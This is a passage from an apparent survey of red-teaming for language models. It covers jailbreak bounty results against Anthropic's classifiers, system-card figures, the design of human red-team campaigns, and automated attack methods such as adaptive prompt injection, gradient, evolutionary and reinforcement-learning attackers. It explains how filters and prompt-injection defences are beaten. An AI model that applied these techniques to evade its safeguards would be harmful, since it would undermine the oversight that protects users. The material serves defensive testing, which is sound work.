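A model can agree enthusiastically to a harmful request and then provide nothing dangerous. Wei and colleagues give the example of a model that, when asked how to make a bomb, describes a bath bomb. They classified such replies as unclear, but counted any reply on the right subject as a success without checking its accuracy. Their count therefore measures how often models failed to refuse, but not how much help an attacker received.

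Jailbreaking a model can make its answers less accurate. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4 a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49% when they wrapped the questions in two jailbreaks that scatter the request and disguise the reply. The first result is little better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so a person who used that jailbreak to obtain dangerous instructions might well receive wrong ones without noticing. But the second jailbreak reduced accuracy less, so a tester can't assume that every jailbreak has such a large effect, and a better one might preserve nearly all of the model's ability.

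Altering a question to get past a safeguard can also remove its harmful meaning. Sharma and colleagues gave a model with no safety training a sample of prompts that testers had written to get past a set of filters. The model produced a sufficiently detailed harmful answer only about 16% of the time, probably because the testers had changed the questions so much that they no longer asked for anything harmful. Testers who have access to such a model can run the same check. If a model that never refuses gives a harmless answer to the altered question, the original safeguard did not need to block it.

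### Why a universal jailbreak is more serious

A universal jailbreak is a strategy that works on the great majority of forbidden questions in a subject. Sharma and colleagues consider it especially dangerous because making something like a chemical weapon involves many steps. A person without expertise needs detailed help with most of them and often can't tell whether an answer is correct.

Suppose that a process has ten steps and that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a full answer for each. The chance of getting all ten is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. With a universal jailbreak that works 95% of the time, the chance is about 60%. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker can't retry, use another jailbreak or find a missing step in a book, so it overstates the protection. But it shows why a universal jailbreak is more urgent to fix than one that works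 on a single question.

This reasoning applies to harms that require a long series of answers. But a single reply can encourage someone to hurt themselves, so an isolated lapse may be just as serious for that kind of harm.

### Testing Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma and colleagues tested safeguards against universal jailbreaks. They added two filters to a model, one for prompts and one for replies, both of which were language models trained as classifiers. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and had another model generate training examples of each. They varied the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and adding known jailbreak techniques. The reply filter checked the reply after every token, so it could stop a harmful answer partway through.

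Anthropic recruited the attackers through HackerOne, a company that organises rewards for finding security flaws. It invited 405 people from 800 applicants, including academics, professional red-teamers and newcomers, and estimates that 183 actively took part. They worked for an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). The hours estimate is based partly on the participants' own reports and may be too high.

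Each participant tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for a reward of up to $15,000. Anthropic told them how the safeguards worked. Another language model judged each reply by comparing it with a list of points that a model without safeguards typically included. A reply passed if it earned at least half the score of an average answer from the model without safeguards. For most of the program, participants learned which of their answers had passed and could resubmit once.

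None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, though nine succeeded on more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as an unrestricted model gave, no report succeeded on more than five questions, though the best participant reached six by combining several reports. The results depended heavily on the choice of questions, because only four reports succeeded on the hardest question and more than 30 succeeded on the easiest.

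The most successful participants mainly exploited the scoring. Some replaced a harmful question with an innocent one on a related subject, and others elicited very long replies that happened to mention many points on the list. Sharma and colleagues therefore think the scores exaggerate how useful the answers were.

One report at first appeared to succeed on all ten questions, but the researchers excluded it because the filter had flagged the replies. A software error had then sent the user up to 128 more tokens. Excluding the report is reasonable in a test of the filter, but it should count as a finding in a test of the whole system, because a real attacker would have received the text.

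The filters that produced this result would have refused about 44% of the conversations on Anthropic's chat service, so the company could not have released them in this form. The researchers then built an improved version for chemical weapons alone. It raised the refusal rate on a sample of 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points and needed 23.7% more computing power. In automated tests it cut the share of successful jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*. But the 183 participants never attacked this version, so it would be wrong to cite their thousands of hours of testing and the small rise in refusals as results for the same system.

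### The later versions

Cunningham and colleagues tested a practical version of the two filters and found more serious gaps. Attackers scattered a forbidden request among harmless material and told the model to reassemble it, or had the model answer in a code that looked harmless when read without the prompt. Thirteen jailbreaks succeeded on more than five of eight questions, by the same half-score rule. Four succeeded on all eight, after an average of 27 hours of work.

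The researchers replaced the two filters with one that reads the reply together with the prompt. This makes a code easier to recognise, but it increased the computation required by half. To reduce this, they added a small first filter that passed only suspicious conversations to the larger one. In the final version, the first stage is a probe that reads the guarded model's internal activations, which the model computes anyway. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage.

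| Version | Serious jailbreaks found | Test queries | Computing cost compared with the separate filters | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply filters | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One filter for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Testers attacked the final version for an estimated 1,736 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, and the one serious jailbreak they found took 30 hours. This version had the lowest rate of serious jailbreaks per query, but the counts are too small to rank the versions reliably. If it were as vulnerable as the separate filters, 198,000 queries would produce about 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, and testers would still find one or none about 12% of the time. The researchers also changed the guarded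 model between versions, and in some cases the questions and rewards. The reduction in the amount of computation required is much better established.

The refusal rate of 0.05% comes from running the final version of the filter on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025 without letting it block anything. This rate includes any harmful queries that the filter correctly flagged, so the rate of wrong refusals should be somewhat lower.

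People in the paid program found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage version without a probe either, but Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that experts outside the program found one with substantial effort and automated tools. Whether a search succeeds therefore depends on the searchers' skill and time as well as on the safeguard. A failed search is good evidence that an ordinary user won't stumble on a universal jailbreak, but much weaker evidence that a determined expert won't find one.

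### Red-teaming figures for current models

Developers publish test results for new models in documents called system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) first gives results for the model without its filters. OpenAI used a fixed set of jailbreaks that automated attackers, including GPT-Red, had written to break earlier models. These are the shares of attacks that the models refused:

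| Type of request | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% |

The table probably overstates the improvement. The attackers wrote the prompts to defeat older GPT models, so low scores for GPT-5.6 Sol were expected, and attacks written for Astra might do better. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training, which makes it less likely that Astra had merely learned to recognise one attacker's style. OpenAI also reports that Astra did better than earlier models against attackers that adapt over several turns. In that test, a model passes at a budget of n attempts only if it resists all n.

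OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes safeguards beyond Astra's trained refusal, including classifiers that can block replies and methods for detecting misuse afterwards. When OpenAI tested the model and its safeguards together, known jailbreaks produced no working software exploits on its benchmark. Automated searches did find new jailbreaks that elicited help with developing exploits, and OpenAI added countermeasures. One part of this work used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on an A100, a type of AI chip, for the target model alone.

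Four private companies also attacked the protected system. Unlike ordinary users, they could see which safeguard had blocked an attempt. OpenAI assessed how much forbidden help a jailbreak unlocked and how much it damaged the model's abilities. None of the companies found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. This test is stricter than counting compliant replies, so the result may not rule out lapses on single questions.

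The protected version of Astra refused more harmful biology requests than GPT-5.6 Sol, but also more harmless ones. In tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it refused 82.9% of the requests it was supposed to refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol, and 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. SecureBio chose requests to test the boundary between the two, so the 4.7% can't be compared with Anthropic's figure of 0.05% of ordinary traffic. A researcher who works with viruses will encounter wrong refusals far more often than the average user.

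Anthropic limits this problem by offering different levels of protection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two forms of one model. Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. In the earlier Claude Fable 5, a classifier passed requests it identified as cybersecurity-related to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, so a false alarm gave the user a weaker answer instead of none. Anthropic judged these safeguards extremely difficult to break, "though not impossible". Testers of such a system need to record which model produced each reply, because a harmful answer from the weaker model may mean that the classifier worked but the weaker model's refusal training failed.

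## How human red-teaming works and what it finds

Organisers choose human testers according to the failures they want to find, because testers have different skills. A chemist can tell whether a model's instructions for synthesising a chemical would work, while a security professional may be better at getting the model to produce them.

### Types of tester

Crowd workers do short paid tasks through online marketplaces. Developers recruit them to hold many conversations about everyday harms such as insults, prejudice and bad advice. The workers need no special training, but many can't judge a technical answer. In Anthropic's 2022 exercise, some workers asked for instructions for making bombs or drugs, and the researchers didn't know whether those workers could assess the replies.

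Subject experts can fill this gap. *OpenAI’s Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how scientists examined the o1 models' ability to plan biological experiments. Other experts contribute knowledge of law, medicine or regional politics. But an expert may not know how to make a model misbehave. *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red-teaming inside companies, notes that effective manual testing takes both subject knowledge and skill in probing models.

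Security professionals look for ways past the safeguards and for weaknesses in the software around the model. Organisers of prize competitions, such as the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, often pay for results and let almost anyone take part, to find the attacks that a persistent outsider would discover.

A company can also use its own employees, who can start early and see confidential material. Ahmad and colleagues argue that outsiders make the results more trustworthy by reducing conflicts of interest. Using outsiders only partly solves the problem, because the developer still chooses them, decides what they may test and controls much of what becomes public. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) reviewed six exercises, mostly from industry, and noted that companies do not disclose all their methods.

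### Running a campaign

OpenAI calls a test with a defined scope a campaign. The organisers begin each campaign with a threat model. Employees set the first priorities because they have seen the early test results, and outside testers then refine these priorities or add to them. For GPT-4, OpenAI gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act on its own. For the image generator DALL-E 3, it was more interested in testers with experience of misleading images and bias.

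Next, the organisers choose which version of the model to test. Testing a version without safeguards shows what the model can do, which helps the developer decide what protection it needs, but some of these findings will be obsolete by the time the model is released. Testing a later version with safeguards shows which failures they still don't prevent. Testers may therefore work on several versions.

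Testers' instructions describe the model, its safeguards and the risks of most interest. They can be open-ended, to discover new risks, or specify the subject and the type of attacker, to examine a known risk. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) gives the o1 campaign as an example. Testers in that campaign examined resistance to jailbreaks, requests for help in planning attacks, uses in the natural sciences, and the models' abilities in AI research.

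The interface also affects what testers find. Testers with direct access through code can send many prompts automatically, while those using the finished product see what an ordinary user would encounter. OpenAI has also used a form that displays several replies side by side so testers can compare them quickly.

For each finding, testers usually record the prompt and reply (or the whole conversation), the type of harm, its severity and the reasons for that rating. The reasons are useful because the developer may disagree about what counts as a failure. After the campaign, employees check whether each example breaks an existing policy. If no policy covers it, they decide whether to write one or change how the model should behave.

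Finally, the developer turns some findings into repeatable tests. Testers of DALL-E 3 found gaps in its protection against misleading, sexually explicit and self-harm images. OpenAI gave their prompts to GPT-4 as examples, and GPT-4 wrote many more. Users' requests reach DALL-E 3 through a language model, so a classifier checked whether that model refused the forbidden requests or rewrote them sufficiently. OpenAI can repeat such a test on a new version without recruiting the testers again. However, GPT-4's prompts are likely to resemble the testers' prompts, so the test may miss kinds of failure that the testers didn't find.

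### What open-ended exploration adds

During red-teaming of GPT-4o, which can hold a spoken conversation, testers found that it sometimes replied in an imitation of the user's voice, although it was not supposed to. A fixed list of known harms based on experience with text models would not have included this failure, because it would cover what a model says, such as insults or dangerous instructions. The words spoken in the imitated voice could be harmless, so a program that checked only a transcript would find nothing wrong.

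After this discovery, OpenAI required the model to use only its preset voices, both to prevent impersonation and because users would not expect to hear their own voices. It added safeguards and an evaluation that detects departures from the preset voice. Someone had to notice this failure before a program could check for it in every new version.

Similarly, GPT-4's testers found that the model could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64. OpenAI then studied whether one model could encode a message that another could read.

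OpenAI chose these examples from its own campaigns. Ahmad and colleagues don't report how many hours of exploration produced nothing new, so the examples show that open-ended testing can find unexpected failures but not how often it does.

### Anthropic's crowd exercise of 2022

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* describes an early exercise with crowd workers. In it, 324 people in the United States attacked four types of chatbot, each in three sizes, between November 2021 and June 2022. They were asked to make the AI "behave badly" and given some suggested topics, but otherwise chose their own methods.

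Each worker wrote a short plan, then talked to a randomly assigned chatbot, usually for one to four turns. At every turn the chatbot offered two replies and the worker chose the more harmful one. This gave the worker two chances to catch a failure and gave Anthropic pairs of replies to train a model that scores harmfulness. At the end, the worker rated the attack from 0 (unsuccessful) to 4 (very successful). By their own ratings, workers succeeded in about 35% of attempts.

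One safeguard, a prompt containing examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, had reduced toxic replies in earlier tests with fixed prompts. It made no discernible difference against the crowd workers, possibly because the fixed prompts were less adversarial. The most resistant chatbot generated 16 replies and showed only the two least harmful, but it tended to avoid harm by being evasive.

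The results depended on the method of judging. According to the automatic harm score, chatbots trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they grew larger, but the workers' ratings showed no clear trend with size. When three reviewers reread 1,000 of the conversations, their agreement with the original workers was only 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

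In the same sample, the most common subjects included discrimination, hate speech and violence. Attempts to elicit lying, cheating and other non-violent misconduct succeeded relatively often, perhaps because they were subtler. Workers also tried 916 times to obtain personal information, but at least some of the addresses they received were invented.

The models were trained partly on program code, yet the researchers saw no attacks that asked for harmful code. In their own informal testing, they also found role-play attacks that worked but were missing from the published data. A large crowd making 38,961 attempts had missed some fairly obvious weaknesses. The chatbots are long out of date, so their failure rates are a poor guide to current models, but a large number of attempts can still make testing look more thorough than it was.

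### Manual judging at DEF CON

The organizers of the second Generative Red Team event, held at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2024, asked participants for evidence of systematic flaws. McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024), in *To Err is AI*, report that 495 people took part over two days. Participants attacked OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, which ran with a filter called WildGuard. They submitted 200 reports and won $7,400 of the $10,000 available.

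A report had to show that the system violated its documentation, which the organisers had deliberately filled with claims the system couldn't meet. A panel of specialists in fields such as language models, security and law judged the reports by hand. To save time, they ran quick checks first and fully examined only the reports that passed. Most reports failed these checks, commonly because they gave one example of a known type of failure and no evidence of a wider pattern.

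The organisers logged every prompt and reply, so participants couldn't mislead the panel by submitting only the failures. Spot checks showed that some participants' arguments did not match their data.

The panel also had to decide what was harmful. Sometimes this depended on why a user wanted the information. It could also depend on culture, since certain depictions of religious figures are illegal or taboo in one culture and celebrated in another. Other reports required legal expertise or research into whether a chemical formula described a dangerous substance. CSET observed that the judges worked nonstop all weekend. McGregor and colleagues advise developers who can't judge reports about a particular use of a model to consider prohibiting that use.

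Most participants tried to get past the filter, but one with a background in policy research examined the uses described in the documentation. These appeared to include legal advice, which OLMo readily gave, sometimes with errors and invented material. The panel changed the documentation to exclude this use. The change warns users who read the documentation, but it does not stop the model from giving legal advice.

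While processing the reports, the panel found a fault in its setup. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the system prompted OLMo again with an added instruction to refuse, instead of inserting a fixed refusal. This made jailbreaks easier, so the successful ones are evidence about that combination of model and filter and may overstate how weak WildGuard is on its own.

### How instructions shape the findings

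Instructions can influence the results of red-teaming if testers look mainly for what the organisers mention. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 of them manual. They identified 13 ways the instructions differed, including length, range of subjects, use of examples and whether they defined harm. The instructions ranged from a single sentence to more than 500 words.

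They then took five sets of instructions written for human testers and had a language model adapt them to physical harm, psychological harm and harm to a person's autonomy. Each set had a broad, an intermediate and a specific version for each type of harm, which made 45 sets in all. For physical harm, the broad version named only that category, the intermediate one named loss of life, and the specific one added instructions for making a particular poison.

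The attacker was also a language model. It wrote 100 attacks for each set of instructions and refined them against five target models, for a total of 22,500. After excluding faulty responses, the researchers had 20,812 results, which another model judged. These are the shares of attempts that succeeded:

| Feature of the instructions | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Harm named broadly | 18.3% |
| Harm named at an intermediate level | 16.1% |
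| Harm named specifically | 17.3% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |
| With examples | 21.7% |
| Without examples | 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm | 15.1% |
| Without definitions of harm | 18.7% |

The effect of naming the harm more precisely in the instructions varied by type of harm, which the averages don't show. For physical harm and harm to autonomy, the success rate fell as the instructions became more specific. For psychological harm, it fell from 20.7% to 16.0% and then rose to 22.7%. Physical-harm attempts against GLM-5.2, a heavily guarded model, succeeded 13.9% of the time with broad instructions but only 5.3% with the most specific ones, probably because naming the poison made the model more likely to refuse.

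The evidence on the other features is weaker. The researchers varied how precisely they named the harm, but they did not vary the examples and definitions in the five originals. The originals with examples may therefore have produced better attacks for some other reason. Results were similar when a stronger model wrote the attacks, but the problem remains because that model used the same five originals.

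The simulations involved no people, which is a more serious limit for anyone planning a human exercise. Language models are very sensitive to wording, whereas a person can ask what the organisers mean or ignore a suggested topic. Anthropic's instructions did not mention code, so the lack of code attacks in its exercise is consistent with instructions influencing people too, but the workers may not have known how to attempt such attacks.

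If the clinic from the earlier example asks human testers to look only for leaked patient records, a clean report is almost no evidence about whether the model gives dangerous medical advice. Feffer and colleagues recommend that organisers disclose their instructions to testers, or at least describe them if publishing the text would be risky. Readers can then tell which failures the testers were looking for.

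### Cost, repetition and skill

Human testing is expensive. Anthropic's crowd workers alone cost at least $60,000, or about $1.50 per attack. The researchers estimated that engineering and computing raised the total at least tenfold, which works out to at least $15 per attack. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that organisations with fewer resources may be unable to run campaigns like OpenAI's on a large scale. Turning findings into automated tests spreads the cost over later versions of the model.

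People also repeat tests slowly. Anthropic's workers completed at least ten conversations an hour, so their 38,961 attacks took up to about 3,900 hours. A program that sends one prompt per second could send that many single messages in 11 hours, though they might not be as good. The DEF CON event used Inspect, a testing framework from the UK's AI Safety Institute. CSET found that such tools make repetition less tedious, but testers still have to work out which failures to look for.

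Testers' output and skill vary greatly. About 50 of Anthropic's workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks, and some workers were much better than others at eliciting harmful replies. A comparison between models could mislead if the best attackers happened to work on one of them. Anthropic reduced this risk by assigning models at random, and its main findings held after it adjusted for ability. At DEF CON, the organisers coached participants in person, and several who had been unfamiliar with systematic evidence were writing good reports by the end. For future events, McGregor and colleagues suggest filtering submissions by a participant's past record, which would save judges time but could exclude capable newcomers.

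Testers' skill matters more as models improve. Ahmad and colleagues expect that safer models will take more effort to break and that fewer people will be able to assess the answers of more knowledgeable models.

### Gaps in language and culture

All of Anthropic's crowd workers were based in the United States. Of the 115 who completed a demographic survey, 94 described themselves as white, one as Hispanic and one as Middle Eastern or North African. None was under 25. Such a group may not recognise an insult or a political rumour that would be obvious in another country, though these figures don't show which failures they missed. Because the attacks were anonymous, the researchers couldn't check whether people of different backgrounds found different failures.

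OpenAI tries to reduce such gaps by considering testers' locations and languages, among other characteristics. GPT-4o's testers had a wide range of voices and accents, and OpenAI used their recordings to test whether the model performed and refused requests equally well for different speakers. Judges need to be diverse too, because they may have to assess outputs whose acceptability depends on local law or custom, as the panel at DEF CON did.

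### How payment changes the search

Paying testers by the conversation can encourage them to produce many similar attacks. Anthropic paid most of its workers $7.50 to $9.50 for every five conversations, so they earned more by working faster. Some reused a template that asked for insulting terms, changing only the target and the first letter. Each variation counted as another attack but revealed little new information.

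The DEF CON organisers had a similar problem. On the first day they introduced $50 prizes for interesting single prompts, alongside $500 prizes for systematic flaws. Participants then submitted so many individual jailbreaks that the panel stopped paying $50 for them at the end of the day. This rule change directed effort back towards wider patterns, but it also partly shaped the mix of reports.

The small prizes also had a benefit. One security engineer began by submitting single jailbreaks and was frustrated when the panel stopped rewarding them. After talking with the judges, he produced more systematic evidence and eventually earned $2,350, mostly from two $500 prizes and a $1,000 bonus. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the early payments. They recommend keeping a small reward for single examples but limiting how many can qualify.

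Paying testers by the hour removes the incentive to work quickly but gives them less reason to persist with a difficult attack. Hourly pay probably suits broad exploration better than a search for one serious jailbreak.

### Distress from harmful material

Testers may have to read violent or abusive text for hours and invent situations that produce more of it. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) cites interviews and press accounts in which testers reported guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and symptoms of post-traumatic stress. Some described moral injury, distress at having done, witnessed or failed to prevent something that violates one's own values.

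Red-teamers may have to write as a racist or an abuser, whereas content moderators, who also see disturbing material, mainly review what others have made. Pendse and colleagues argue that this active role carries its own risks, even though no real person is on the other side. They cite a virtual-reality experiment in which participants gave electric shocks to a simulated learner. Participants showed physical signs of stress despite knowing that she wasn't real, and they still reacted, though less strongly, when they communicated with her only through text. This makes the argument plausible, but a short experiment can't show how often red-teaming causes lasting harm. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) points out that little empirical research exists on the question.

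Anthropic's results were more reassuring. On a scale from 0 to 4, reviewers who reread the attacks rated "upset" 0.31 and "ashamed" 0.24 on average. But only 15 people answered this optional survey, some of them repeatedly, and anyone who found the work upsetting could have stopped before answering. The survey also covered only reviewers, so it doesn't directly measure how writing the attacks affects people.

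Anthropic warned workers about the material, let them choose their subjects and encouraged breaks. Reviewers could preview and skip conversations and talk to colleagues and researchers in a shared chat channel, and they earned an hourly wage with no quota. Ahmad and colleagues also consider mental health support and informed consent necessary. Volunteers and crowd workers depend on whatever protections the organisers choose to provide. Confidentiality rules can add to the strain if they keep testers from discussing their work with outsiders.

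Letting testers avoid distressing subjects protects them but may leave those subjects poorly tested. Child abuse, self-harm and terrorism were among the less common topics in Anthropic's sample. An organiser who needs to cover them can recruit people who have agreed to that work and have professional support.

Automation can reduce this exposure, but someone still has to check the results. Feffer and colleagues used language models for the attacks and the judging, but had to read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm when they reviewed the output.

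## How automated attackers search for failures

An automated attacker writes an attack, runs it on the target, scores the result and uses the score to decide what to try next. Nasr and colleagues see this loop behind most attacks that adapt to their target, including those by people, who also read a reply and revise their prompt. In outline, the program works like this:

```
history = starting attempts (may be empty)

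repeat until the budget is spent:
    attack  = propose(goal, history)
    output  = run(target, attack)
    score   = judge(goal, output)
    history = update(history, attack, output, score)

return the best attacks, for repeated testing
```

The budget can be a limit on queries, time or money. The steps can be very simple. In JustAsk, the program for extracting system prompts described earlier, the "propose" step picks one of 28 techniques and the "update" step recalculates their average success. In other programs, a language model reads the earlier attempts and then writes each attack from scratch.

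### Replaying old attacks and adapting to the target

Some automated tests have no update step. They send the target a fixed list of known attacks and count the successes. These tests take few resources and are easy to repeat, so they are useful for checking whether an old fault has come back after a model update. But if the developer has trained the model on the same or similar attacks, a low success rate shows only that the model resists that list.

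Nasr and colleagues compared a fixed attack with an adaptive search on 80 test cases from AgentDojo, a public set of agent tasks that includes prompt injections. The percentages are shares of test cases in which an attack succeeded:

| Target | Fixed attack | Adaptive search (up to 800 queries) | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |
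| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 37 |

MetaSecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with extra training against prompt injection. In tests with the fixed attack, that training appeared to work very well, and GPT-5 Mini appeared completely safe.

The table doesn't show how much of the difference comes from adapting, because the search could also make far more attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) separates these effects by giving an attacking model a fixed number of queries to a target. In one condition the attacker made independent attempts, and in the other it saw the result of each attempt before writing the next. It broke more test cases when it could see the results, especially when it was allowed more queries.

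An attacker can also adapt to a particular safeguard. MELON, one of 12 published defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, runs an agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, MELON flags them as the result of a planted instruction. The adaptive search beat MELON in 76% of cases on Llama 3.3 70B when the attacker had no information about how it worked, and in 95% when the attacker had its description and code. Attack success rates were originally reported as near zero for most of the 12 defences, and adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of them. These defences and models date from 2025 or earlier, but testers should still give the attacker information about the safeguards it faces.

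### Gradient methods

A gradient method needs the target's weights. The tester chooses the opening words of a compliant reply and adds a string of arbitrary tokens to the request. The program then changes the string to reduce

loss = −log P(chosen opening | request and string)

The loss is zero if the model is certain to start with the chosen opening, and it grows as that opening becomes less likely.

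If the string has 20 tokens and the model knows 100,000, there are about two million ways to change a single token, which is too many to test. The program uses the gradient to estimate which changes would reduce the loss most, tests some of these, keeps the best one and calculates a new gradient. The best-known method of this kind, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), dates from 2023. Nasr and colleagues report that it uses 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries for one 20-token string.

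Gradient attacks usually fail because they misestimate the effect of replacing a token. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, but replacing one token with another is a jump, and small changes in wording can shift a model's behaviour unpredictably. Nasr and colleagues consider current gradient methods unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly with text. Still, their gradient attack beat one defence, a specially optimised system prompt, in 96% of cases, compared with 98% for their reinforcement learning attack.

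A tester attacking a closed model this way has to use strings found on an open one, and Wallace and colleagues note that such attacks often transfer poorly. The strings are also usually gibberish, so testers learn more from them about the limits of a model's resistance than about what real users are likely to type.

### Evolutionary search

Evolutionary search can work using only the target's output. The program stores earlier attempts with their scores. It repeatedly selects a few, has a language model try to improve them, runs the new versions and adds them to the store. Successful wording therefore tends to persist and appear in more of the later attempts.

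In the version by Nasr and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro did the rewriting. It received the attacker's goal and a selection of past attempts, some high-scoring and some random, with feedback on each. A separate critic model scored how close each attempt had come to succeeding. The search used at most 800 queries to the target per test case, plus calls to the rewriting model and the critic. Those 800 queries are about 0.3% of the number in the GCG example, although each query to an agent can involve many steps.

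The search often gets stuck. Most runs made little progress after 100 to 200 queries, and results varied greatly between runs. A promising early attempt can lead the program to use its remaining queries on variations of an idea that never quite works. Nasr and colleagues suspect that several parallel searches would do better than a single long search and would break GPT-5 Mini more often, but they did not test this.

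The search also doesn't make the rewriting model any better at attacking. The program keeps what it finds only in its store of attempts, which may be of little use against a different target.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning changes the attacking model's weights. The model writes attacks and receives a score for each, and training makes it more likely to write attacks like those that scored well. This method can work with the target's output alone, although Nasr and colleagues also used token probabilities to calculate most of their scores.

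Their attacker had five rounds in each session. In every round it saw the target's response and the score, considered what had gone wrong and wrote another attack. The session's result was its best score. The researchers ran 32 separate sessions for each test case, which makes 160 queries to the target, and then updated the attacker with a method called GRPO. GRPO compares each session with the others on the same case:

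advantage = (session's score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

Training makes the output from sessions with a positive advantage more likely and the output from the others less likely.

Training an attacker requires many queries and enough computing power to train a language model, but the attacker can then use what it has learned on other targets. Progress can be sudden. Against one defence, almost all of the attacker's early prompts failed. About halfway through training, it found a few that partly worked and quickly refined them into an attack that exploited details of the defence.

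An attacker trained with reinforcement learning may settle on a single trick, or learn to exploit errors in the scoring instead of weaknesses in the target. Training is also unstable, so two runs with the same settings can produce attackers of very different quality.

### Why a yes-or-no score gives little guidance

Suppose an automated attacker is trying to write a referral letter that makes a clinic's booking assistant leak a patient's details. The assistant has to treat the letter's text as an instruction, look up another patient's record and email it to an outside address. If each of these happens with one in ten random rewordings, independently of the others, all three happen together in one attempt out of 1,000.

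If the score is only yes or no, the attacker will receive about 1,000 "no" scores before its first success. A letter that got the assistant to look up the record scores the same as one it ignored, so the program has no basis for building on the better letter. Nasr and colleagues observe that this essentially turns the search into random guessing. GRPO has the same problem. If all 32 sessions fail and score zero, each score equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing.

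A graded score can record how far each attempt got, so the attacker can keep wording that achieves the first step while it works on the second. If each of three steps has a one in ten chance of success, the attacker needs about 10 attempts per step, or about 30 in total. The reduction in attempts would be smaller in practice, because wording that helps with one step may interfere with another.

In the evolutionary search by Nasr and colleagues, the critic gave each attempt a score from 1 to 10 and written feedback. The feedback can be more useful than the score, because the model rewriting the attack can use details such as whether the assistant found the record but asked for confirmation before sending it. A safeguard's confidence score can also guide an attacker. When the researchers tested filters against prompt injection, they let the attacker see the filter's confidence as well as its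 decision, and a developer who shows users this number accidentally gives attackers the same help.

A graded score guides the search but should not decide what counts as a finding. An attempt that scores 9 out of 10 may have leaked nothing, so the clinic's testers would still count a finding only if a planted code appeared in an email to an outside address.

### Rewarding difference as well as success

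An attacker trained only to succeed is not rewarded for varying its methods. If one trick works 90% of the time and another 80%, it maximises its reward by always using the first. The early attacker by Perez and colleagues behaved like this, constantly using the word "invisible". Such an attacker is of limited use to a developer, because after the developer blocks the first trick, the second remains undiscovered and still works 80% of the time.

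Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI addressed this problem in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (December 2024) by separating the choice of goals from the attacks themselves. A language model first produced thousands of goals, which gave the attacker varied tasks from the start. Each goal came with its own question for a judge to use in deciding whether the attack had succeeded, such as whether the reply urges the user to exercise daily. These separate questions also allowed the researchers to train an attacker for indirect prompt injection, where no single rule for success fits every goal.

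The attacker then made a series of attempts at each goal and could see its earlier ones. Its reward for an attempt was

reward = success × closeness to an example × difference from earlier attempts × brevity

The closeness term applied only to the first attempt and kept it similar to a sample attack for the assigned goal. The difference term applied to each later attempt and equaled 1 minus its embedding similarity to the most similar earlier attempt. The researchers added the brevity term because the attacker could otherwise make an attack look new by padding it with irrelevant text.

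They multiplied the terms so that the attacker could not neglect any of them. Suppose an attempt is completely different from earlier ones (1.0) but fails (0). If the two values were added, it would earn as much as a perfect success that repeated an earlier attack. When the values are multiplied, both attempts earn nothing. An attempt with 0.6 for success and 0.5 for difference earns 0.3.

An attacker can easily make an attack look different by changing its subject, for example by using the same story template for car theft and for money laundering. The researchers therefore removed the part of the embeddings that reflected the goal before measuring how much attacks differed, so that they were comparing mainly style.

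They tested the method by trying to elicit unsafe replies from GPT-4 Turbo, with ten attempts at each of 654 goals. Higher values for variety mean that an attacker's attempts differed more in style:

| Attacker | Successful attempts | Variety of style |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 1% | 0.67 |
| Rewarded for success | 96% | 0.05 |
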